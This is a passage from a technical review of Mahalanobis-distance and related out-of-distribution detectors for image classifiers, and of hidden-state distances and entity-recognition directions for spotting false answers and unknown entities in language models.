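h_c = 1/N_c + MD_c²/N

where N_c is the number of training images in class c and N is the total. When all classes are the same size, the class-wise score therefore ranks images by their leverage in whichever class makes it smallest.

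Lee and colleagues tested the score on a network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with pictures of house numbers as the OOD cases. The distance alone had an FPR@95 of 45.5%, compared with 67.5% for the classifier's confidence. They then added two steps. The first moves each image slightly closer to its nearest class before scoring, which helps separate the two kinds of image, and the second combines distances from several layers. Either step alone reduced the FPR@95 to below 9%, and both together reduced it to 3.6%. Most of the improvement over the classifier's confidence therefore came from the added steps. An older method that also adjusts the image had an FPR@95 of 13.5%, which is better than the distance alone.

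### Subtracting a background distance

Ren and colleagues proposed a relative version of the score in 2021:

relative score = (smallest MD_c²) − MD₀²

Here MD₀ is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean, computed with the covariance of all the training images around that mean. It ranks points in the same order as leverage, so the relative score subtracts the plain classical check from the class-wise one. Ren and colleagues' reasoning, as Müller and Hein (2025) explain in *Mahalanobis++*, was that for OOD images that resemble the training classes, a detector should compare the likelihoods of two models, one with classes and one without.

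We can see the difference by adding a second direction to the earlier example of two clusters with means of −10 and 10 and a standard deviation of 1. In this second direction, both clusters have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The last column of the table gives the probability of the more likely cluster under the same normal model.

| Point | Plain squared distance | Class-wise | Relative | Highest probability |
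|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0), a cluster mean | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 1.00 |
| (0, 0), between the clusters | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| (10, 6), to the side of a cluster | 37.0 | 36 | −1.0 | 1.00 |
| (16, 0), beyond a cluster | 2.5 | 36 | 33.5 | 1.00 |

The plain distance is large only for (10, 6), while the class-wise distance is large for all three unusual points. The relative score misses (10, 6) because the clusters do not differ in the second direction, so the displacement there cancels out. This cancellation can help in a network with hundreds of such directions, where ordinary variation could otherwise hide a smaller but more informative displacement between the classes. It hurts detection if OOD cases differ from the training data mainly in those directions.

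### Why the length of the vector matters

The class-wise distance works well on some networks and badly on others. Müller and Hein traced much of this to the lengths of the feature vectors. If a class followed a normal distribution in about a thousand dimensions, its vectors would have nearly the same length. In SwinV2-B, one of the networks with poor results, the lengths varied far more than that, both within and between classes.

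Variation in vector length can make a very short vector look familiar. Suppose the vectors of one class point in nearly the same direction, scattered by about six degrees. Their lengths have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. A tiny vector at right angles to them is only about two standard deviations from the class mean. If we first divide every vector by its length, the same vector is more than ten standard deviations away.

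Mahalanobis++ differs from the standard Mahalanobis detector only in rescaling all vectors to length 1 before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. This reduced SwinV2-B's FPR@95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. NINCO is a set of photographs that its makers checked by hand to remove objects from the training classes. Müller and Hein also tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five OOD collections. The mean FPR@95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and only three networks did not improve. Two of those three used a training recipe that already produced vectors of fairly constant length.

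Normalization also fixed failures on simple synthetic images. Müller and Hein tested 17 types, such as plain black images, and counted a type as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of its images. For three networks, normalization reduced the number of failed types from 5, 10 and 14 to zero. Images with little variation often produce small activations, and so short vectors.

Mahalanobis++ discards the lengths of feature vectors, so it cannot detect an image whose feature vector is unusual only in length. The CALM grade for atoms avoids this by keeping the logarithms of the lengths.

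### Scores built differently

**Maximum softmax probability.** A classifier's last layer gives each class a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits l_c into probabilities:

p_c = exp(l_c)/Σ_k exp(l_k)

This detector flags an image if its highest probability is low. The classical counterpart is the fitted probability in a logistic regression, which does not measure distance from any data. For example, logits of 3, 0 and 0 give a highest probability of 0.91. If the features double and the last layer has no constant terms, the logits become 6, 0 and 0, and the probability rises to 0.995. So an image can be far from all the training images and still get a high probability. Bartley and colleagues warned about similar behaviour in the variance of predicted probabilities.

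**Maximum logit.** This detector uses the largest logit without applying the softmax function. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 10, 7 and 7 give the same probabilities as 3, 0 and 0, but the largest logit is 10 instead of 3. Apart from a constant, a logit is the length of the feature vector times the length of the class's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. So the maximum logit has no close classical counterpart and tends to make long feature vectors look familiar, whereas the unnormalized Mahalanobis distance can do this for short ones.

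**Nearest-neighbour detectors** score an image by its distance to the kth nearest training image, usually after normalizing the vectors. This score resembles the nearest-neighbour distances and density estimates that chemists use. It doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it also doesn't adjust for the data varying more in some directions than in others. The detector must store the training vectors and search them for each new image.

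**ViM** (virtual-logit matching) combines a classical residual check with the classifier's confidence. The residual is the part of the feature vector outside the main principal components. Chemists use its size, called the orthogonal distance or Q, to check a sample's spectrum. According to *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026), ViM turns the size of the residual into the logit of an extra, virtual class, then applies softmax to all the logits together. If the real logits are 3, 0 and 0 and the virtual one is 2, the virtual class gets a probability of 0.25. If a larger residual raises the virtual logit to 5, the probability rises to 0.87.

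### Results on ImageNet

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, compared these scores on many backbones, the pretrained networks that supply the features. They used ImageNet as the in-distribution data and five OOD collections. The table gives the average FPR@95 in per cent. The 12 backbones in the first column were all last trained on ImageNet, while the larger group includes some that were not.

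| Score | 12 backbones, five collections | 21 backbones, five collections | 21 backbones, NINCO only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7 | 51.6 | 55.8 |
| Maximum logit | 53.0 | 49.6 | 63.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 40.1 | 42.3 | 49.3 |
| ViM | 38.2 | 37.7 | 51.5 |
| Class-wise Mahalanobis | 37.2 | 40.4 | 46.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 37.2 | 38.3 | 42.8 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 36.0 | 37.6 | 45.0 |
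| Relative, with normalized vectors | 36.1 | 37.5 | 42.1 |

On the 12 backbones, every score that uses distances or residuals beats the two that use only the classifier's output by at least 12 points. The better scores differ much less from one another, and their ranking changes from column to column. ViM performs about as well as Mahalanobis++ over all five collections but clearly worse on NINCO. Even the best scores wrongly accept more than a third of the OOD images.

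These averages also combine very easy cases with very hard ones. With DINOv2 as the backbone, the class-wise distance wrongly accepted 1.4% of images from iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of wild species, and 77.3% of images from SSB-Hard, whose categories are similar to the ImageNet classes.

Distance-based detectors do not always outperform maximum softmax probability, which uses the classifier's confidence. In Kim and Yoon's tests on a small network trained on CIFAR-100, the class-wise distance had an AUROC of 0.669, compared with 0.787 for maximum softmax probability. Mahalanobis++ had 0.828, so a modest change to the vectors can determine whether the distance does better or worse than the confidence score.

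### Why do the results depend on the backbone?

Janiak and colleagues found that no score was best on every backbone. On a version of EVA02 whose final training used a larger set of ImageNet categories, FPR@95 was 56.5% with the class-wise distance and 36.7% with the relative score. On DINOv2, the relative score increased it from 33.8% to 41.4%. The maximum logit was 15 points better than maximum softmax probability on one large vision transformer, but eight points worse on another. A backbone's classification accuracy was a poor predictor of how well the detectors worked on it.

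To explain these differences, they looked for properties of the training features that predict how well Mahalanobis scores will do. Their predictor is the product of two quantities:

- Local intrinsic dimensionality, m, estimates in how many directions the data vary around a typical point. If data fill m dimensions, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows in proportion to r^m, so the distances to a point's 50 nearest neighbours give an estimate of m.
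- The within-class spectral slope, s, shows how quickly the variance within classes falls from one principal direction to the next. To find it, we sort the variances from largest to smallest and fit a straight line to their logarithms. A steep slope means that the variation within classes is concentrated in a few directions.

Backbones with a lower m|s| tended to have a lower FPR@95 with every version of Mahalanobis distance tested. Since m|s| can be calculated without OOD images, we could use it to judge a backbone in advance.

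They also used the product to decide how strongly to normalize. They divided each vector by its length raised to a power β, so β = 0 leaves the vectors unchanged and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best β varied widely among backbones and OOD collections, and was sometimes negative, which increases differences in length. Choosing β for each backbone from the training features lowered the average FPR@95 over the 12 backbones from 36.0% to 35.3%.

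This rule makes the predictor harder to interpret. It usually picks a β close to the one that maximizes m|s|, but when Janiak and colleagues compared backbones, a lower m|s| went with better detection. They point out that a relation across backbones need not hold within a single backbone. The product may therefore be useful for prediction without being the reason a detector works.

Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to the directions with the least variance, and these are another source of disagreement. Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, argue that a general-purpose image model has many directions that a particular dataset hardly uses, and that these mostly add noise. They keep only enough directions to cover 95% or 99% of the variance within classes, depending on how quickly the variance falls across directions. With three models trained to match images with captions, this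 beat both ordinary class-wise Mahalanobis distance and Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. The AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.906 for one model on the OOD images least like ImageNet, but many of the other gains were around 0.01.

Yet Janiak and colleagues found that one vision transformer achieved its best FPR@95 mainly from its low-variance directions. Whether dropping these directions removes noise or useful information seems to depend on the backbone, so a number of components chosen for one network should be tested before it is used on another.

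Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, also conclude that the best detector depends on the features. They used four smaller image datasets and two main types of network, trained in several ways. They grouped the OOD collections by how much they differ from the training images, and used statistical tests to find groups of detectors that performed too similarly to tell apart.

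On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best when the OOD images were similar to the training images, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images became less similar. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the top groups consisted mainly of detectors that measure residuals or how well a few components reconstruct the features. Simple probability scores were best at finding ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong, on both types of network.

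They then tried to predict good detectors from eight measures of neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's features to gather tightly around evenly spaced class means. A predictor trained on one convolutional network design produced a shortlist of detectors for another design, without using any OOD images. The shortlist's regret, meaning how far its best detector fell behind the best one available, was on average 55% to 80% lower than that of the best single detector chosen in advance. This comparison favours the shortlist because it is scored by its best detector, which a user would still have to identify.

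### More distances and more layers

Kim and Yoon's detector, MahaVar, uses the distances to all the classes instead of only the nearest. An ordinary image is usually close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances vary a lot. An OOD image tends to be far from all of them. MahaVar therefore starts from Mahalanobis++ and treats an image as more familiar if its distances have a high variance:

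familiarity = −(smallest MD_c²) + α · (variance of MD_c² over the classes)

On ImageNet, averaged over three backbones and five OOD collections, this reduced the FPR@95 from 47.4% for Mahalanobis++ to 44.7%. The rate was 62.9% for the class-wise distance without normalization, 54.7% for ViM and 63.1% for nearest neighbours. The variance works only as a supplement, since its AUROC alone was 0.599. Kim and Yoon chose α using a validation set that includes OOD images, which may not be available to someone who doesn't know what OOD inputs to expect.

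The benefit was smallest on the vision transformer, where the AUROC rose by only 0.003. Kim and Yoon's theory assumes the class means are all equally far apart. A thousand such means need at least 999 dimensions, and this network has only 768 features.

*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) introduces PRISM, which combines features from several layers. PRISM averages each layer's activations over the image, rescales each layer's vector to length 1 and joins the vectors. It then keeps 512 principal components and multiplies the class-wise squared Mahalanobis distance inside this subspace by the squared distance from the subspace. These two distances are nearly the same as the scores chemists call T² and Q, except that the first uses class labels.

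Krumpl and colleagues compared PRISM with 22 other detectors on ordinary photographs, medical images and industrial inspection images. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Score | Photographs | Medical | Industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.815 | 0.578 | 0.731 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.860 | 0.755 | 0.925 |
| ViM | 0.852 | 0.810 | 0.945 |
| Class-wise Mahalanobis | 0.808 | 0.835 | 0.953 |
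| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.865 | 0.629 | 0.920 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.872 | 0.841 | 0.961 |
| PRISM | 0.904 | 0.949 | 0.966 |

The relative score is better than the class-wise distance on photographs but far worse on medical images, probably because a different scanner or an unfamiliar instrument changes the features in ways that have little to do with the classes. The background distance, which the relative score subtracts, would then contain much of the evidence. Krumpl and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their results for the two parts of PRISM are consistent with it. On medical images, the distance outside the subspace had an AUROC of 0.957 by itself, better than the distance inside (0.914) and slightly better than the full method. On ImageNet, the distance outside had an AUROC of only 0.764, compared with 0.899 for the distance inside.

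The choice of layers also depends on the kind of image. Krumpl and colleagues tested Lee and colleagues' method, which uses OOD examples to weight layers. It had the best average on medical images, 0.984, but only 0.544 on ImageNet. PRISM avoids choosing such weights, and it added less than 1% to the running time when the network processed at least 16 images at once.

### What this means for leverage and hull tests

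None of the results tables above includes plain leverage. Janiak and colleagues examined the ordinary Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean, which gives the same ranking, but they report how it relates to the geometry of the features and not its average FPR@95. The evidence about leverage is therefore indirect. Leverage handles clusters poorly, which should matter a great deal when there are a thousand classes, and subtracting the overall distance from the class-wise distance often improves detection on photographs. But the medical results suggest that leverage may still be useful for detecting changes that affect all classes alike.

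These comparisons don't include a convex hull test either, and a yes-or-no version would be hard to add. FPR@95 requires a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, but with hundreds of features the hull would contain almost none of them. Distance to the hull could be compared fairly because it allows any threshold, but it would have to beat nearest-neighbour distance, which is easier to compute.

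The better detectors also raise problems when applied to a relation map, which usually has fewer known people than dimensions. The covariance matrix is usually easy to estimate for ImageNet, because it has more than a million training images and the backbones typically have about a thousand features. For a relation map, the covariance would need one of the repairs for small samples, and the benchmarks don't show which detector would then do best. To use the class-wise distance for native language, we could group the people by language, but some languages would have only a few speakers.

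Mahalanobis distance has the advantage of not requiring classes. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) uses it for regression as well as classification, gradually replacing a model's prediction with a fallback as the distance grows. By default, the fallback for regression is a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the model's predictions on its training data. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh stress that a distance can help decide when to stop trusting a model but not what to predict instead. For a relation map, the equivalent fallback would be something like the average object vector, which might also lead to a plausible but wrong answer.

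The biggest difference is in what counts as OOD, since these benchmarks mostly test whether a detector can recognize an object from outside the training classes. Ha Songmin is a new member of a familiar category, people with Korean names, and would probably be closest to real people in that category. The nearest equivalent in an image benchmark is a new photograph of a dog breed from the training set, which a good detector should accept as in-distribution.

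## Can distances between hidden states reveal unknown entities and false answers?

Researchers have tested Mahalanobis distance on language models mainly as a way to find false answers, usually computing it from the tokens of the answer rather than the name in the question. The distance alone has often done little better than guessing, but it works better as an input to a predictor trained on answers labelled right or wrong. For unknown entities, the best evidence concerns particular directions in representation space, found by comparing known names with unknown ones.

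### From token vectors to a score for an answer

In a model with 32 layers, an answer of 20 tokens has 640 vectors, one per token at each layer. The older approach averages the answer's token vectors at one layer and measures how far this average is from the reference sample. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) instead compute a distance for each token and then average the distances.

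The order of averaging and measuring distance matters because unusual tokens can cancel out. Suppose the reference vectors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and an answer has two tokens, at 5 and −5. Their average is 0, which has a squared distance of 0, but each token has a squared distance of 25.

The token-level method works as follows:

1. Give the model questions or tasks with known answers, and record the vectors of every token it generates.
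2. Keep only the tokens from good answers. For short answers, this means an exact match with the correct one. For summaries and most long answers, it means a score above 0.3 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether one text supports another.
3. For each layer l, compute the mean **μ**_l and covariance matrix Σ_l of these token vectors.
4. For a new answer with T tokens, average the squared distances of its token vectors **h**_t:

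score_l = (1/T) Σ_t (**h**_t − **μ**_l)'Σ_l⁻¹(**h**_t − **μ**_l)

Vazhentsev and colleagues filter the answers because a model's training data is usually unavailable, and the model may do badly on parts of it. The reference sample therefore represents good answers, not everything the model has seen. It is also much larger than the sample for a relation map, since 2,000 answers of 20 tokens give 40,000 vectors, although vectors from the same answer resemble one another. A relative version of the distance subtracts the distance to a background sample of text that the model generated for other prompts.

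### The raw distance and the trained predictor

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested these scores on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with eleven datasets, including summaries, general knowledge, medical questions and mathematics. They measured performance with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is based on how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the answers with the highest scores are rejected. A PRR of 1 means that rejecting answers by score works as well as rejecting them by their actual quality, and 0 means it works no better than rejecting them at random.

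Distances computed from averaged vectors had a PRR close to or below zero in most cases. They were informative only on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, but did no better there than the probability the model assigned to its own answer. Token-level distances did better on every dataset except one, usually at the middle layers. Filtering the reference answers consistently helped, raising the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on two datasets.

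The largest gains came from training a linear regression to predict an answer's quality from its distances at all layers, which Vazhentsev and colleagues first reduce to ten principal components. Training requires bad answers as well as good ones. The regression's inputs can also include the sequence probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer. The table gives the PRR on Llama 3.1 8B, using relative distances.

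| Dataset | Sequence probability, no training | Predictor with distances only | Predictor with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.419 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 |

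TriviaQA is the dataset most similar to asking for somebody's native language. On it, even the trained distances are far worse than the sequence probability, and adding the distances to the sequence probability gains only 0.015. The distances help much more with mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

Across all the datasets, the predictor with both inputs had the best average rank of 14 methods, 2.94, compared with 7.81 for sequence probability. SAPLMA, which *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) lists beside Mahalanobis distance, trains a small neural network directly on the hidden state and had an average rank of 5.50. The distance-based predictors added 5% to 8% to the running time, whereas methods that ask the model the same question several times added at least 315%.

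Much of this advantage depends on training and testing on the same kind of question. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained on the other datasets and tested on a new one, the predictor with both inputs ranked 3.00 on average among eight methods, behind sequence probability at 2.29. Another way of combining the two scores still came first, at 1.71. SAPLMA tied for last.

### How the distances did in later comparisons

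Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 scores on three small open models from 2023, using the older approach of averaging the vectors first. The table gives AUROCs for detecting bad answers, averaged over the three models. RAGTruth tests whether a text is faithful to documents supplied with the prompt. PreciseWikiQA has questions with short factual answers, and LongWiki has questions with long ones. In NonExistentRefusal, every question is about something invented, and an answer counts as bad if it treats the thing as real.

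| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Robust distance | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Probability per token | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
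| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Length of the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

The robust distance reduces the number of dimensions and then uses the minimum covariance determinant. Claim-conditioned probability checks whether the likely alternatives to each token would contradict it. Semantic entropy samples ten answers, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups.

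The plain and relative distances were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model, and the robust distance was among them in 7. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that false answers don't necessarily look unusual, because the same model generates them.

However, an AUROC of 0.27 is far from chance. Bad answers were usually closer to the reference mean than good ones, and reversing the score would give 0.73. Length may explain this, because an average over many tokens tends to lie closer to the overall mean, and longer texts in RAGTruth contain more errors. For Llama 2 13B, the share of bad answers rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Length may also explain part of the success of sequence probability, which falls with every extra token. Probability per token avoids this problem, and its AUROC was below 0.5 on both RAGTruth and NonExistentRefusal.

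The reference sample could be another reason. Agnimo and colleagues fitted the distances on a training set from each task, apparently without filtering out bad answers. In NonExistentRefusal, the models accepted the invented thing as real in 83% to 96% of the test questions. If the training set was similar, refusals would have been unusual, so these good answers would have had the largest distances. This task also can't show whether a distance separates known from unknown entities, because it has no known ones.

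Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the token-level distance more fairly in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*. They used the relative version, without a trained predictor, as a baseline on six datasets. The table gives the average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Score | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative token-level distance | 0.515 | 0.535 | 0.613 |
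| Perplexity | 0.655 | 0.720 | 0.663 |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 0.792 | 0.800 | 0.765 |

The raw distance can be informative, but not reliably. On simple questions about Wikidata facts, it had an AUROC of 0.47 on Gemma 3 4B but 0.71 on Llama 3 8B, where it was about as good as perplexity, which is based on the probability per token.

### Distances from right and wrong answers

Xu and colleagues' own method also uses Mahalanobis distance, but applies it to features that describe how each token's vector changes from layer to layer, rather than to the hidden states themselves. Some features measure how much a layer's MLP, the part of the layer thought to store facts, contributes to the vector. Others measure how far the vector rotates, or its angle to the average vectors of right and wrong answers. For a model with 32 layers, this gives 252 numbers per token.

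They then compute two distances, d_right from the tokens of right answers and d_wrong from the tokens of wrong ones. A program based on decision trees combines these with the token's probability. If the features of each group follow a normal distribution, then

d_right² − d_wrong² = 2 log(p_wrong/p_right) + constant

where p_wrong and p_right are the probability densities of the token's features in the two groups. Statisticians know this comparison as quadratic discriminant analysis. It is a classifier trained on labelled examples, so its success tells us little about a distance computed from good examples alone.

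Xu and colleagues also gave most of the baseline scores a similar training step, which often made them worse. Training alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but they don't test how much of it comes from the new features and how much from having examples of wrong answers. They call right answers "in-distribution" and wrong ones "out-of-distribution", but a model can be wrong about something that was in its training data, so the results are about errors rather than extrapolation.

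The method uses conformal calibration to decide when the model should abstain. Suppose a model is right half the time, and the abstention threshold keeps 60% of its answers and 80% of the right ones. Then 0.8 × 0.5/0.6, or 67%, of the kept answers are right. Xu and colleagues derive a lower bound for this share from the calibration questions. They treat the model's accuracy on those questions as its true accuracy, so the bound is only approximate when there are few questions.

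### Directions for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues looked for signs of recognition at the last token of the name, before the model starts to answer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each vector **s** as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

**s** ≈ Σ_j a_j**d**_j + **c**

Here **c** is constant, and most of the activations a_j are zero for any given token. Each entry j in the dictionary is called a latent.

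For each latent, they subtracted how often it was active on known entities from how often it was active on unknown ones. For example, a latent that is active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known names scores 0.75. They did this separately for basketball players, films, cities and songs, and chose the latent with the highest minimum score across the four types. They excluded latents that were often active on random text. They repeated the procedure with the subtraction reversed to find a latent for known entities.

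In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent was active on the invented player Wilson Brown, the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues also collected 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Unknown-entity latents were more active on these titles, and known-entity latents were less active.

They then tested whether the latents affect the model's answers. Steering adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the hidden state:

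**s**_new = **s** + α**d**

Steering the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with the unknown-entity direction made it refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also refused a question about a well-known player. Steering with the known-entity direction made it refuse slightly less often and invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The autoencoder was trained on the base model, so the chat model's refusals seem to build on a distinction the base model already makes.

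Ferrando and colleagues steered the model by adding a vector about twice as long as the original hidden state. Such a large intervention shows what the direction can do, but the model may not use it that way in normal operation. As a better test, they changed the model's weights so that no layer could add anything in the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. They also found a plausible mechanism. Attention heads copy information between tokens, and some of them retrieve facts about an entity from its name. These heads attend more to known names, and steering with the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to known names. The effects on refusal were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

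*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) audits the same two latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, to distinguish the effects of steering with a feature from the model's own use of it. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) supports the broader idea that models have an identifiable recognition step. The researchers looked for single neurons that respond consistently to one entity, such as Barack Obama, across different prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the best candidates for 200 popular entities were in the first six layers. Reversing the neuron's activation selectively damaged recall of its entity in 131 cases.

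Yona and colleagues also replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated the neuron for the missing entity. The right answer was then among the model's top five next tokens for 63.3% of questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated the neuron for another entity. The evidence was weaker in the other six models. They didn't test the directions for known and unknown entities, but an unfamiliar name might be one that activates no such neuron.

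Ferrando and colleagues also searched for latents that predict errors, using the last token before the answer, which can reflect the whole question. The best one in Gemma 2B separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. This test excluded questions the model refused to answer.

### A direction or a distance?

The unknown-entity direction and Mahalanobis distance are sensitive to different things. Suppose vectors have 4,096 entries, those of known entities follow a normal distribution, and we rescale the space so that their standard deviation is 1 in every direction. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unknown entities if their vectors have the same distribution except for a shifted mean.

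| Shift of the unknown entities | Position along the learned direction | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations, in the learned direction | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| 30 standard deviations, at right angles to it | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The squared distance of a known entity averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. A shift of 3 adds only 9 to the average, which is much smaller than the ordinary variation from the other directions. If we kept just 20 dimensions and the useful direction was among them, the AUROC for the distance would rise to about 0.80. But without examples of unknown entities, we wouldn't know which dimensions to keep.

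The main drawback of a learned direction is that it needs those examples. Their labels can be wrong, and the direction may not respond to a kind of unfamiliar entity missing from them. A distance needs only examples of known entities and can detect a large shift in any direction, including one nobody expected.

The classical way to find a direction from labelled examples is Fisher's linear discriminant, Σ⁻¹(**μ**_unknown − **μ**_known). It uses the same inverse covariance matrix as Mahalanobis distance, so with a few hundred names it needs the same corrections. The sparse autoencoder avoids this problem because it learns its dictionary from unlabelled text and needs the labelled names only to choose a latent. Ferrando and colleagues didn't compare their latents with a Mahalanobis distance on the same names, so we don't know how much better the latents are in practice.

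### The evidence on relation maps

A limited search found no study that computes leverage or hull membership for a fitted relation map and compares known entities with invented ones. The results on distances between hidden states are not a substitute for such a study.

Most of them concern the tokens of the answer. If a model says that Ha Songmin's native language is Korean, the vector for "Korean" may look ordinary even if the vector for the name does not. Most also separate wrong answers from right ones rather than invented people from real ones. Ferrando and colleagues used the token where a relation map starts, but they used unknown entities to choose their directions, and leverage does not use such entities.

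Studies of relation maps have the opposite limitation. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear maps on 80% of the subjects for each relation and tested them on the other 20%. The held-out subjects came from real-world facts, and the test measured whether a map found the right object, not how far the subject was from the training sample. SyntHal, the benchmark from Lu and colleagues, uses invented subjects but measures linearity only for whole relations.

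A direct test would fit a relation map on some of the people a model knows. It would then compute ridge leverage and distance to the hull for the remaining known people, for obscure real people and for invented ones. The names would have to be similar in origin, spelling and number of tokens, or the scores might only detect odd names. Researchers could calculate one AUROC for separating invented people from real ones and another for separating wrong answers about real people from right ones. Leverage would be worth using only if it improved detection beyond what sequence probability and the unknown-entity direction achieve, since both are available for the same questions.

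## Which errors do distance checks miss?

A distance check misses an error when the model answers wrongly about an input whose vector is at an ordinary distance from the data. The network may never have learned the features that would set the input apart, or the error may depend on what is asked about the subject, which the subject's vector doesn't encode. An unfamiliar input's vector can even lie closer to the centre of the data than a familiar input's. Distance checks also flag some correct answers.

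### Features that don't separate the cases

No distance formula can separate two groups that have the same vectors. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks that was about 95% accurate on those classes, but it mapped dogs to much the same vectors as cats, so Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537.

To estimate how much of a detector's error comes from such overlap, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both ImageNet images and OOD images, which a real detector never sees in advance. They treat one minus its AUROC on held-out images as an irreducible error for every feature-based detector. This is an estimate of the limit rather than a proven bound, because a linear classifier only uses position along one direction. If the ordinary images formed a ball and the OOD images a shell around it, the oracle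 would have an AUROC of about 0.5, while Mahalanobis distance would have an AUROC of 1.

Another test measured Mahalanobis distance along only the most useful directions. It computed principal components from the ordinary and OOD images together and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever gave the best AUROC. Across four ImageNet networks, this raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. In the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. These networks had learned features that separate the ordinary images from the OOD ones, but ordinary variation in the other directions hid the difference.

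Choosing the directions this way requires examples of the OOD images, and a choice that works for one kind may fail for another. With one transformer, using 32 components improved detection of ImageNet-OOD, a collection of objects from outside the ImageNet classes, but worsened detection of textures and wild species. Adding an "anything else" class to a classifier has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there.

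A more accurate description of the ordinary cases doesn't necessarily improve detection either. In one of their examples, ordinary cases have a mean of 0, OOD cases have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Distance from the true mean has an AUROC of 0.86, while distance from a point far to the left of both groups, which is a poor estimate of the mean, has an AUROC of 0.92. They found the same conflict in the features of a ResNet-50, where moving the covariance matrix from its estimated value towards the identity matrix made it describe the ordinary images less well but improved detection of ImageNet-OOD.

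Large networks trained on varied data learn many more features, which reduces overlaps like that of cats and dogs but doesn't eliminate them. In tests by Li and colleagues, maximum softmax probability wrongly accepted 83% of ImageNet-OOD images at the usual threshold with the small ResNet-18, compared with 56% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the largest model they tested. Even with the largest model's features, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%, and the best practical detector did clearly worse than the oracle at every model size. Choosing the best directions recovered much of the difference, so a detector needs a way to choose directions even when the features are richer.

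Some of the improvement may also come from familiarity. In a comparison of 54 models, detection of ImageNet-OOD improved sharply for those trained first on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that the ImageNet-OOD images come from. Detection of invented people can't improve this way, because the training data contain nothing about them. For names, irrelevant directions are the more likely problem, since Ferrando and colleagues found directions that distinguish known entities from unknown ones.

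Training can also make features worse for detection while improving accuracy. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested a penalty that pulls each image's features towards its class mean. On CIFAR-10 it improved classification but lowered the average AUROC for detecting OOD images from 0.948 to 0.937. The difference is small, and part of the detector was trained on images of house numbers, which also made up one of the three OOD test sets.

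### The same score for every relation

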